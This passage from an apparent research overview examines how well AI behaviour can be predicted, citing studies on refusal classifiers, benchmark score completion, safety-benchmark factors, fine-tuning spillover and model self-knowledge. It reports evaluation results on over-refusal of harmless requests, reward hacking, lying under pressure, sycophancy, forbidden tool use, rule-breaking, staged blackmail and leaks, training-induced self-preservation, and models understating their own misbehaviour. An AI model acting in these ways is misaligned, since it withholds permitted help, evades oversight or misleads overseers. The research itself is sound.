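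Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models. Anthropic's classifier blocked 794 of the prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 790, so just over half of the refusals came from the classifier. Of the blocked prompts, 517 came from test sets whose creators consider the requests harmless. For GPT-5.6 Sol, blocks made up about 12 per cent of refusals. The two Gemini models had very few blocks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had none.

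The classifier also changes Opus 5's profile, because it blocks far more prompts in some test sets than in others. The table gives percentages of all prompts in four of the sets. The first three contain harmless requests that may look harmful, and StrongREJECT contains harmful ones.

| Test set | Opus 5: blocked | Opus 5: model refuses | Opus 5: total | Gemini 3 Flash: model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
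| OR-Bench-Hard | 17.4 | 6.2 | 23.6 | 7.0 |
| FalseReject | 13.0 | 15.7 | 28.7 | 15.2 |
| EVOREFUSE | 10.1 | 2.2 | 12.3 | 2.7 |
| StrongREJECT | 16.3 | 80.8 | 97.1 | 94.9 |

On the three sets of harmless requests, the rates of written refusals from Opus 5 and Gemini 3 Flash differ by less than one percentage point. But a customer would see Opus 5 refuse roughly two to five times as often, and could easily mistake this for a difference between the models. On StrongREJECT, the total refusal rates are close. Counting only written refusals there would make Opus 5 look more permissive than it is, because some harmful requests never reached it. It refused about 97 per cent of those that did.

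A classifier that targets one subject can make a model's behaviour differ especially sharply by topic. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 rejected biology requests outright far more often than requests on other topics, and they attribute this to a classifier that Anthropic had deployed with the model. The classifier blocked even a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. *RefusalBench* also reports high refusal rates for Claude models. Its researchers suspected that Anthropic's filters were responsible but could not confirm it.

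Subtracting the blocks doesn't show what Opus 5 would do without the classifier, because the model might have refused some of the blocked prompts itself. To find out, a researcher would have to send it those prompts with the classifier switched off, which only Anthropic can do. The total rate is the right one for predicting what a customer will experience, but it may change whenever Anthropic adjusts the classifier, even if the model stays the same.

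## How well do other models predict a given model?

A developer who wants to know how a new model will behave usually has measurements of older models. For the invented models A and B, B's refusal rates predicted A's less accurately than a flat guess did. Real models have more in common than A and B do, but how much more depends on what the developer wants to predict. Test scores are the easiest to predict, because a model that does well on one difficult test usually does well on others.

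### Filling in a table of scores

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Only 23.3 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs had scores, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. Matrix completion estimates the missing entries in a table from the known ones. Online shops use it to predict a customer's rating of a film from other customers' ratings.

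The version that Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose first converts percentages to logits and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. It then predicts each score as

score = overall level + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The first three terms correspond to the grand mean, the level offset and the shared pattern, with benchmarks in place of topics. The last two terms represent only the part of idiosyncrasy that follows a pattern across many models. Every model has two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and every benchmark has two, v₁ and v₂. If a model's numbers are 1 and −0.5 and a benchmark's are 0.4 and 0.6, the model's predicted score on that benchmark is (1 × 0.4) + (−0.5 × 0.6) = 0.1 higher than the first three terms alone would give.

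A computer finds these numbers by repeating two steps. It holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed and finds the model numbers that best reproduce the known scores, then holds the models' numbers fixed and recalculates the benchmarks' numbers. A penalty on large numbers keeps the method from fitting noise. For a new model, a handful of known scores is enough to estimate its offset and its two numbers, and the formula then predicts its scores on all the other benchmarks.

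Two results suggest that two factors are enough. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores and predicted them with a simpler method that has no offsets, the error was lowest with two factors. And in parts of the table without gaps, two factors explained between 91 and 98 per cent of the variation among models. The second result is limited evidence because these parts are small. One has 42 models but only four benchmarks. Another has 13 benchmarks but only six models, whose scores can differ in at most five independent ways, so two factors are bound to explain much of the variation. The first result shows only how many factors improve prediction when the table has so many gaps. There could be a third factor that the data are too sparse to estimate.

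In the completed table, the first factor is general capability, and all 133 benchmarks count towards it in the same direction. The second factor contrasts coding and long documents with web search and competition mathematics. It has little to do with how capable a model is overall. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, ranks above GPT-5.5 on it.

The median error for hidden scores was 4.6 points. Part of this error reflects disagreement among the published scores, which come from developers and outside testers using different settings. A model's score on the same test can vary by 1 to 3 points from run to run, and by more than 5 if the testing software differs. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, the completed table had them in the right order 92 per cent of the time.

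GPT-5.5 had a median error of 3.5 points when given the scores of five similar models for each prediction. Its error rose to 4.7 points when the names of models and benchmarks were removed. Part of its accuracy therefore depended on the names, and it may have memorised some of the scores.

### How few scores are enough, and when the predictions fail

Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the most informative benchmarks by starting with none and repeatedly adding the one that most reduced the prediction error. The first five were three tests of knowledge and reasoning (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU-Pro), the Codeforces programming contests, and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles. When only these five scores were known for a model, the median error in predicting its published scores was 3.93 points. With five cheaper benchmarks, the median error was 4.55 points.

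Both figures make the predictions look somewhat more accurate than they are, because they include the five known scores as predictions with zero error, and because the researchers chose the benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error. The researchers describe the sets of benchmarks as specific to this table, not as a permanent list.

A stricter test used 27 models and predicted each one only from models released before it. For the typical model, the median error was 9.20 points with one randomly chosen score known, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Known scores again count as zero error, which exaggerates the improvement from knowing more scores. If a model has 21 scores and ten are known, the median of all 21 errors is the smallest error among the 11 predicted scores.

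Predictions were worse for benchmarks with widely varying scores, few tested models, or no similar benchmark. They were also worse for weaker models, models with few known scores, models that don't reason at length before answering, and models whose scores don't closely match any other model's. New models were harder to predict from old models than from more recent ones. Removing a model's closest matches increased the error, while removing all models from the same company had no clear effect. Having other models with similar scores therefore matters more for prediction than having other models from the same company. A model with unusual strengths is hard to predict because it has no close match.

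### Safety scores have less in common

Only a few of the 133 benchmarks test conduct, so the results provide little evidence about whether capable models behave alike. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied eight safety benchmarks with about 5,000 usable items. They fitted the two-parameter extension of the Rasch model to each benchmark separately, which gave every language model one "ability" per benchmark. On a test of harmful requests, a high ability means the model readily refuses. They then looked for common factors in the abilities of 134 models.

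One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance in these abilities, two explained 69 per cent and three explained 77 per cent. For capability scores, the best single factor explained at least 78 per cent of the variance in every part of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table that had no missing entries. The two studies used different methods and very different numbers of benchmarks, so the exact difference means little, but safety scores clearly have less in common with each other than capability scores do.

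Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the three factors as follows:

- Refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, where a model scores well by answering harmless requests that look harmful.
- Truthfulness. This factor combines TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with Do-Not-Answer, which was meant to test refusals. It is almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
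- Contextual harm. This covers another test of harmful requests and a test on health questions, and correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65.

The factor labels are loose, as Do-Not-Answer's place under truthfulness suggests, and the statistical criteria disagree about whether the third factor is needed. The researchers' firm conclusion is that there are at least two factors.

The negative correlations make averages less informative. A model that refuses more of everything scores higher on HarmBench and lower on OR-Bench-Hard, so a plain average of the two partly cancels out the difference between models that the tests measure, and on its own it predicts neither score well. The negative correlations aren't why one factor explains so little, because a factor can give a benchmark a negative weight.

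Even all eight abilities together don't determine a model's answers. Of the 8,911 pairs of models, 41 were so close on every benchmark that a 40-item test could not tell them apart. Yet the models in these pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. Some of this disagreement is noise, because the researchers collected only one answer per item. When they tested the same models again, results changed on 2.8 per cent of Do-Not-Answer items and 25 per cent of TruthfulQA items, where small changes in wording can alter the score. But noise can't explain all the differences between individual models, because their patterns of answers persisted when they were retested. Using answers to only 500 items, the researchers matched 13 of the 14 retested models to their earlier records.

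### Predicting conduct topic by topic

A factor common to several benchmarks helps predict whether a model that is strict on one test will be strict on another, but not which topics it will be strict on. Blandfort and Pawar tested topic-by-topic prediction for nine evaluations and 12 models from six companies. Six of the models are small or medium-sized, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. They mainly wanted to find out whether models can describe their own behaviour, which requires knowing how much of that behaviour anyone could predict without asking the models.

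Each evaluation measures every model's behaviour rate on every topic. The cross-model mean predicts the target model's rate on a topic by averaging the other models' rates on it, using no information about the target model. When GPT-5.5 with reasoning is the target, the average leaves out GPT-5.5 without reasoning, because the two are the same network in different modes. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across topics.

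In all but one evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar split the topics into a development set, on which they tuned their methods, and a test set, which they scored once, after writing down their main claims. The table gives the average correlation on the test set.

| Evaluation | What the rate measures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Choosing an exam answer it believes wrong because it earns more points | 0.89 |
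| Capability | Answering exam questions correctly | 0.83 |
| MASK | Contradicting its own stated belief under pressure | 0.73 |
| Sycophancy | Giving up a correct exam answer when the user pushes back | 0.67 |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.46 |
| τ²-bench, transfer | Handing an airline customer over to a human | 0.38 |
| DiscrimEval | Favouring some demographic groups in decisions such as loans | 0.31 |
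| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die in staged scenarios | 0.30 |
| τ²-bench, policy | Breaking the airline's rules for an insistent customer | −0.09 |

Predictions from other models scored 0.53 on average over all models and evaluations, far above the 0.04 for models' own descriptions of their behaviour. The most important result, though, is how widely the scores varied between evaluations. Other models' behaviour was a very good guide to the exam subjects in which a model would game the scoring, but it was no help in predicting which airline rules the model would break.

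The figure for reward hacking may be high because its topics are the same exam subjects as in the capability test, and models largely agree on which subjects are hard. If a model takes the extra points mainly where it is unsure of the right answer, the shared pattern in reward hacking partly reflects how hard each subject is. Other models might predict reward hacking in programming tasks much less well.

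The correlation of −0.09 for rule-breaking is very uncertain. Like the 0.38 for handing customers over, it is based on only seven topics per model, and with so few topics, two unrelated profiles will often correlate at 0.4 or −0.4 by chance. On the development set the correlation was +0.32. These results suggest that models share a weak pattern of rule-breaking, or perhaps none, but not that they tend to do the opposite of each other.

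Some models are also more typical than others. The cross-model mean reached 0.71 for DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning and 0.42 without it, averaged over the evaluations available for each model. Claude Sonnet 5 without reasoning was the least predictable, at 0.35.

### Allowing for noise

A low correlation can mean that a model differs from the others or that its rates are too noisy to predict. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach. They simulate two new rounds of measurement from the model's measured rate on each topic and the number of answers behind it, treating the measured rates as the true ones. The reliability of the model's profile across topics is the correlation between the two rounds, averaged over 300 repetitions.

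The ceiling is the square root of the reliability, so a reliability of 0.81 means a ceiling of 0.9. The ceiling is higher than the reliability because both rounds contain noise, while a perfect predictor loses accuracy only through noise in the measured rates.

Blandfort and Pawar dropped a model from an evaluation if its reliability on that evaluation was below 0.5. They also dropped nine cases in which a model never showed the behaviour on any test topic. These exclusions left 93 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation. For instance, GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool on the PropensityBench test topics in either of its settings. Such a model has no profile to predict, though its behaviour may be the easiest to forecast. The correlations for dangerous behaviour therefore cover only models that sometimes misbehave.

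### How much is particular to the model?

With the ceiling, Blandfort and Pawar can estimate how much of a profile other models leave unexplained. Suppose the measured rates y are the sum of true rates t and noise e. The square of the ceiling c is the part of the variance that is not noise:

c² = var(t) / var(y)

Noise in the target model's rates has nothing to do with the prediction, so it only dilutes the correlation. If the prediction correlates with the true rates at ρ, it correlates with the measured rates at

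r = ρc

Hence ρ = r/c. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that a straight-line prediction explains, so (r/c)² is the share of the reliable variation that the cross-model mean explains. What remains is the model-specific share:

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

The estimated share was about 0.04 for capability, 0.10 for reward hacking, 0.62 for forbidden tools, 0.69 for handing customers over, 0.76 for demographic bias and 0.97 for breaking airline rules. If the ceiling is 0.9, a share of 0.04 allows a correlation of 0.9 × √0.96 = 0.88, while a share of 0.97 allows only 0.9 × √0.03 = 0.16.

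Sycophancy lies in between. With the same assumed ceiling, its correlation of 0.67 implies that about 45% of the reliable variation is specific to the individual model. Other models are still a useful guide to the subjects on which a model gives in.

The share for rule-breaking is uncertain because it is based on seven topics. With a ceiling of 0.9, the development set's correlation of 0.32 would lower the share from 0.97 to 0.87, which is still very high. Blandfort and Pawar use the shares only to rank the evaluations, and even the ranking is partly unstable. They had predicted that forbidden tools would be among the two highest, but it came fourth. The share is also an upper limit on what a model could know about itself, since some stable quirks may be impossible for any model to report.

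### Why the share changes with the other models

The model-specific share can't be compared directly with the percentage of variance due to idiosyncrasy, although the two sound alike. In the study of word ratings described earlier, idiosyncrasy accounted for 16.9 per cent of the total variance, which includes level offsets and noise. The model-specific share leaves both out.

The share also depends on how good the average of the other models is. Let S be the variance of the shared pattern and I that of idiosyncrasy, the same for every model. If N other models go into the average, and their rates contain no noise, the squared correlation with the target model's true profile is

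ρ² = S² / ((S + I)(S + I/N))

The term I/N stands for the other models' peculiarities that remain in their average. For the word ratings, S is 32.1 and I is 16.9, which gives a model-specific share of 0.57 with one other model, 0.38 with nine and 0.34 with an unlimited number. The share falls even though the target model's profile stays the same. A share of 0.38 and an idiosyncrasy of 16.9 per cent can therefore describe the same data.

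The choice of models to average matters just as much. The refusal rates of the invented models A and B are uncorrelated, so if B is the only other model, A's model-specific share is 1. Suppose a third model has exactly the same rates as A. The average of B and this third model is 20 per cent on medicine and law and 40 per cent on chemistry and politics. A's rates correlate with this average at 0.71, which reduces A's share to 0.5. A developer can therefore make a model look less idiosyncratic by adding closely related models to the comparison.

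If the target resembles some models more than others, giving those models more weight may predict it better than a plain average does. Part of the "model-specific" share would then not be specific to the model. Finding out which models the target resembles requires some measurements of it, which matrix completion uses and the cross-model mean does not need.

### Right pattern, wrong level

Correlation measures whether a prediction gets the pattern of highs and lows right. It doesn't change if all the predicted rates are too high by the same amount. For example, if a model refuses 20 percentage points more than A on every topic, A's refusal rates correlate perfectly with that model's, but using them as predictions would give rates that are all 20 points too low.

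In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the cross-model mean missed the measured rate by an average of 18 percentage points. Its average bias, which counts overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative, was only −1 point. This small bias doesn't show that the predictions were accurate, because when researchers predict each model in a group from the rest, the overestimates for some models almost automatically balance the underestimates for others.

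The right measure depends on the decision. A tester with time to examine only a few topics needs to know where problems are most likely, and a good correlation is enough for that. A company that will release a model only if it breaks rules in fewer than 1 per cent of cases needs to know the model's actual rate, and other models' rates can be far from it even when the correlation is high.

### Predicting what training will do

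Developers also want to predict how further training will change a model. Training one trait into a model often changes others, an effect called spillover. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured spillover for 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism, sycophancy and caring about the user, in three models: Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, the base model it was made from, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B from the chip company Nvidia.

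In the main experiment they fine-tuned a fresh copy of each model on 50 example answers that display one trait. They then tested the copy on all 24 traits, with another model judging how strongly each answer showed the trait in question, from 0 to 100. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

S(A → B) = score on B after training A − score on B before

where the scores are average logits of the judge's marks, divided by their spread so that traits are comparable. Each model thus has a table of spillovers, with a row for every trait trained and a column for every trait tested. Hunter and colleagues compared predicted and measured spillovers by rank correlation, which uses only their order. They left out the effect of training on the trained trait itself, as well as runs in which the training had failed to change that trait.

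Some of the spillovers are worrying. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, and training a model to claim that it is sentient increased its drive for self-preservation. People would not have predicted the first effect by intuition, since they don't usually think of cooperative people as harmful.

The best predictor of a model's spillovers was the same training applied to the other two models, at 0.71. The alternatives did worse:

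| Prediction of spillover from fine-tuning | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect on that trait of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| The model's own forecasts | about 0.24 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the trait definitions and test questions, but no results. It made a single forecast for all three models, so it could not capture the differences between them, but its score was low mainly because it failed to predict the pattern they share. The three models' spillover tables correlated with each other at 0.69 on average, so a forecast that captured everything they share could have scored roughly 0.8. A trial run on another model shows this shared pattern directly.

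Some traits change in much the same way whatever the training is for, which Hunter and colleagues call drift. Almost any fine-tuning made Qwen3.5-9B care less about the user and refuse fewer harmful requests. Its drift pointed towards its own base model, as if new training removed some of what Alibaba had added. A prediction based on drift alone, which ignores the trait being trained, reaches 0.58 (third row of the table). Much of the 0.71 may likewise come from traits that shift easily in all three models, and less from detailed similarities in how training A changes B.

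Two of the three models are also siblings. Sharing a pretraining run made refusal profiles much more alike in the experiments with 150 small models, and it could do the same for spillover. The average of 0.69 over the three pairs includes the sibling pair, so it doesn't show how well Nemotron agrees with the Qwen models. Being siblings may not always make models more alike, however, because a base model can't drift towards itself in the way Qwen3.5-9B did. A developer whose new model has no sibling to test the training on can't count on 0.71.

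How well other models predict spillover also depends on how the researchers changed the model. The predictions scored 0.83 when the researchers used written instructions instead of training, 0.63 when they used reinforcement learning, and 0.54 when they put example answers in the prompt. All the models also learned from the same 50 answers per trait, which inevitably display other traits. If the examples of cooperation also sound blunt, every model may become blunter, and the agreement between models would then come partly from the data.

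Hunter and colleagues attribute the disagreement among the three models to differences between them. But they trained each model only once for each trait and method, so there is no estimate of the noise ceiling, the best prediction possible given random variation between training runs. If retraining the same model with a different random seed noticeably changed its table of spillovers, some of the disagreement would be due to chance, and 0.71 could be closer to that ceiling than it looks.

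## What do a model's own examples and self-descriptions add?

Predicting the target model's idiosyncrasies requires information about the model itself, because other models don't share them. Two kinds of information are easy to obtain, namely the model's measured behaviour on other topics and its own description of how it behaves.

### What a few measured topics reveal

A model's level offset is the same on every topic, so a tester who knows the shared pattern can estimate the offset by averaging the model's differences from that pattern over the measured topics. Suppose a model's idiosyncrasies are typically 10 points in size and unrelated to each other. With 25 measured topics, the tester can estimate the offset to within about 2 points (10 divided by the square root of 25). The prediction for a 26th topic will still be off by about 10 points, because the model's idiosyncrasy there is unrelated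 to those on the measured topics.

A handful of results can even make a prediction worse. Suppose a tester knows the shared pattern and model A's refusal rates on medicine, law and politics, and wants to predict its rate on chemistry. A is 10 points below the shared pattern on medicine, 10 above it on law and 10 below it on politics, so A appears to refuse about 3 points less than average. The tester therefore lowers the chemistry prediction from the shared pattern's 40 per cent to 37, but A refuses 50 per cent.

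Knowing the level offset also doesn't improve a correlation across topics, because correlation ignores constant differences. Examples raise the correlation only if they help the predictor guess the shared pattern, or if the model's idiosyncrasies are related across topics, for example if a model that is unusually strict on chemistry is also unusually strict on biology.

On eight of their nine evaluations, Blandfort and Pawar showed each model some of its own measured rates, such as how often it had given up correct answers in several exam subjects, and asked it to predict its rates on other topics. The average correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.19. When they gave the same record to an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, the correlation was 0.28. Using the cross-model mean as the prediction gave a correlation of about 0.55 on the same eight evaluations.

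The analyst did best on behaviours that other models' results also predicted well. It scored 0.66 on lying under pressure and 0.48 on reward hacking, but −0.04 on demographic bias and −0.12 on breaking airline rules, where most of the reliable variation is specific to the model. The airline figure is based on only seven topics. The examples therefore seem to have helped mainly to predict the pattern that models share. Even on forbidden tools, where the analyst scored 0.35, the cross-model mean did better.

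The analyst may have beaten the models at predicting themselves only because it is better at reading a record. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar used five evaluations in which six of the smaller models read each other's records as well as their own. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's, so being the subject of the record gave no advantage.

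The researchers also had a language model write new scenarios from a short description of each topic, then measured how the target model behaved in them. This was the most expensive method, and its correlation averaged only 0.14. The exception was the test that stages blackmail, leaks and letting someone die, where the correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.30 for the cross-model mean. But it fell to 0.27 when the scenario writer could see the real test material. The writer then copied the format, an inbox full of emails, but rarely the pressure that led models to misbehave.

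### Forecasters trained on one model

A few rates may simply be too little to learn from. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, instead trained a predictor on many of one model's answers. Their main target was OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The forecaster is a separate copy of the target, retrained to output numbers instead of text. It reads a question together with the target's reasoning and answer, and predicts one of two things:

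- *rerun consistency*, the probability that the target would give the same answer if asked again
- *counterfactual sensitivity*, how much removing each part of the question would reduce the probability of that answer.

To obtain the true values, the researchers ran the target ten times on every question and ten times on every shortened version.

The trained forecasters did better than much larger models that read the same reasoning as ordinary text. With Qwen3.5-2B as the target, the forecaster's rank correlation was 0.65 for sensitivity and 0.74 for consistency, compared with 0.52 and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.6. OLMo did worse than both its forecaster and the larger models when it read its own reasoning, so having produced the reasoning was little help in interpreting it.

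A harder test for a forecaster is a kind of task it was not trained on. Levy and colleagues trained OLMo's forecaster on two of three datasets and tested it on the third, before and after briefly training it on that dataset too. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Dataset left out | Sensitivity, before | Sensitivity, after | Consistency, before | Consistency, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 0.368 | 0.641 | 0.242 | 0.539 |
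| Logic puzzles | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.005 | 0.438 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.650 | 0.846 | 0.118 | 0.193 |

Without examples from the new dataset, the forecaster could partly predict which parts of a question mattered, but could barely predict how consistently OLMo would answer. Transfer worked better within a dataset. A forecaster given examples of other factual claims, but none about numbers, reached 0.565 and 0.311 on numerical claims, outperforming the larger models on both tasks.

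These results don't show how much the forecaster learned about OLMo in particular. A version given only the question still reached 0.567 for sensitivity, compared with 0.723 for the full version, which was also given OLMo's reasoning and answer. Some parts of a question probably matter to any competent model. A forecaster trained on other models' answers would show how much of the accuracy is specific to OLMo, but Levy and colleagues did not test one. The reasoning mattered mainly for consistency, where leaving it out lowered the correlation from 0.568 to 0.316. For sensitivity, leaving it out made almost no difference (0.714) as long as the forecaster had the answer.

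### Inferring a belief from several answers

If a model's answers to different questions about the same case depend on a common judgement, a predictor could infer that judgement from some answers and use it to predict the rest. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each of 500 cases per domain. Three asked how likely something was, such as whether a patient had kidney disease, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

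They describe each case by a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. "Belief" here is only a name for a number that helps to predict answers. Many of the decision questions gave the model a threshold τ, such as "test if the probability is above 20 per cent". The probability that the model decides to act is then

logit Pr(act) = α + β (logit z − logit τ)

where α is a general leaning towards acting and β shows how closely the model's decisions follow its belief. Take a model with no general leaning (α = 0) and a belief of 25 per cent that a patient is ill. If β is 10, it orders the test 95 per cent of the time when the threshold is 20 per cent and 2 per cent of the time when the threshold is 33 per cent. If β is 2, the figures are 64 and 31 per cent, so the decisions are much harder to predict.

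For the most capable models, predictions of decisions from a belief inferred from the answers about likelihood put 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predicting the answers about likelihood from a belief inferred from the decisions worked about as well. Accuracy broadly rose with capability and was much lower for weaker models.

Smolin and Wilder then tested predictions in new framings and domains. The same threshold can also be expressed as a bet at certain odds, or as a statement that missing an illness is several times worse than a needless test. They fitted α and β on two framings and predicted decisions in the third, did the same with three domains, and also changed both at once. Predictions for the strongest models stayed accurate in all three tests. Weaker models often had different thresholds in different framings, and many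 were more reluctant to act when the decision was described as a bet.

However, only the link between belief and decision carries over to the new domain. The belief about each new patient or player still has to come from the model's other answers about that case. The study therefore shows that a capable model is consistent with itself, but not that it differs from other models. Two capable models given the same medical record may well form the same belief, and Smolin and Wilder don't compare predictions from a model's own answers with predictions from another model's answers.

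Even a model's own belief varies somewhat. When two of the models reasoned about a case several times before giving probabilities, about half of the variation within a case came from which piece of reasoning they happened to write.

For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive value of all the other answers together. A model's stated judgement can therefore predict its behaviour very well, at least when the judgement and the decision are about the same patient.

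### Asking a model how it behaves

It works much less well when the question is about the model. Blandfort and Pawar described a type of situation to each model, such as a user disputing a correct answer in a given exam subject, and asked how often it would give in. They then repeated the test with the exact questions on which they had measured the behaviour. As a control, they asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows the average correlations between the models' predictions and the measured rates.

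| Evaluation | About itself, from a description | About itself, from the exact questions | About AI agents in general, from the exact questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Capability | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| MASK (lying under pressure) | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Sycophancy | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| PropensityBench (forbidden tools) | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| τ²-bench, transfer to a human | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
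| DiscrimEval (demographic bias) | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Agentic misalignment | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| τ²-bench, breaking airline rules | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Average | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

When the models were given only a description, their answers were almost useless for predicting their behaviour. Giving them the exact questions helped, but they did just as well when they were not asked about themselves. The average of what other models said about themselves predicted the target model better still, with a correlation of 0.35. Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models.

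In another test, each of the six smaller models predicted the exam results of all six, including its own, with the models identified by name. The other five models all predicted Llama 3.3's strong and weak subjects better than Llama 3.3 did.

The answers based on the exact questions may reflect a small amount of self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar removed what the cross-model mean predicts, these answers still correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.12, and at 0.21 for sycophancy. But the remaining correlation could also come from reading the questions carefully, which any other model could do.

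The models' answers about themselves are also biased in their own favour. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when shown the exact questions. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. The bias was strongest for forbidden tools, where every model said it would not use them in any situation, and the predictions were on average 42 points too low.

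These denials might conceal knowledge that the models have. A survey technique for sensitive subjects lets people say how many items on a list apply to them without saying which. When Blandfort and Pawar used it on the six smaller models, the correlation was 0.00. Rewording the question in slang and adding that models do this all the time raised one model's correlation on forbidden tools to 0.47, but did not work on the others. More detail about the test made some denials worse. On average, one Gemini model predicted that it would game an exam's scoring 75 per cent of the time, but the prediction fell to 0 per cent once the question spelled out that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points.

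Random variation in the answers doesn't explain this either, because the models answered very consistently when asked again. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned from their training text how AI assistants generally behave, and that nothing in training rewards them for keeping track of their own peculiarities. Larger models did not describe themselves measurably better than smaller ones, though the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

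### Explaining a single decision

Models do better at explaining a decision they have just made. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and asked for a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. Another model then predicted the first model's answer to a case that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. It made one prediction from the original answer alone and another from the answer and explanation together. The 7,000 pairs of cases came from seven datasets on health, business, income and moral dilemmas.

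The researchers' measure, *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG), is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so its NSG is 30 per cent. An NSG of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative NSG means it made predictions worse. The 18 models' explanations had NSGs of 11 to 37 per cent, averaged over five predictor models.

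An explanation could help simply because it is a sensible account of the case, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations were better in all five families compared, even when the other model was stronger. The advantage ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, for example, the NSG was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with other models'.

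This is better evidence of self-knowledge than anything in Blandfort and Pawar's study, but the advantage of a model's own explanations is small. Other models' explanations produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Part of the advantage may also come from the reasoning that most of the models wrote before answering, which the other models couldn't see. The Gemma models, the only family that didn't reason first, had the smallest advantage.

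Explanations can also mislead. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, explaining that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Explanations helped least on these moral dilemmas (an average NSG of 6 per cent) and most on diabetes (43 per cent).

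The datasets describe cases by a fixed list of features, so an explanation could mention only a few things. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd responses to more natural prompts, mostly from real user conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When an automated investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

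The researchers used thousands of such experiments to test how well Claude Opus 4.8 could judge whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. They then let it use three kinds of tools that translate a model's internal activations into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.814 without tools and 0.808 to 0.812 with them. The tools' output often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never included the causal link between them.

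This result is about reading a model's activations, so it doesn't contradict Mayne and colleagues' finding about explanations that models write themselves. But it shows that information from inside a model doesn't always help predict what the model will do.

### Do the two results conflict?

Blandfort and Pawar found next to no self-knowledge and Mayne and colleagues found some, but they tested very different tasks. A model predicting how often it would give in on chemistry questions has to estimate the combined result of many conversations it has never had. A model explaining a diagnosis has to name what mattered in one case, and the predictor already has the model's answer for that case. If the explanation mentions the patient's age, the predictor can work out what the model would answer if the patient were younger. A model could explain its answer well for every patient without being able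 to estimate how often it recommends tests overall.

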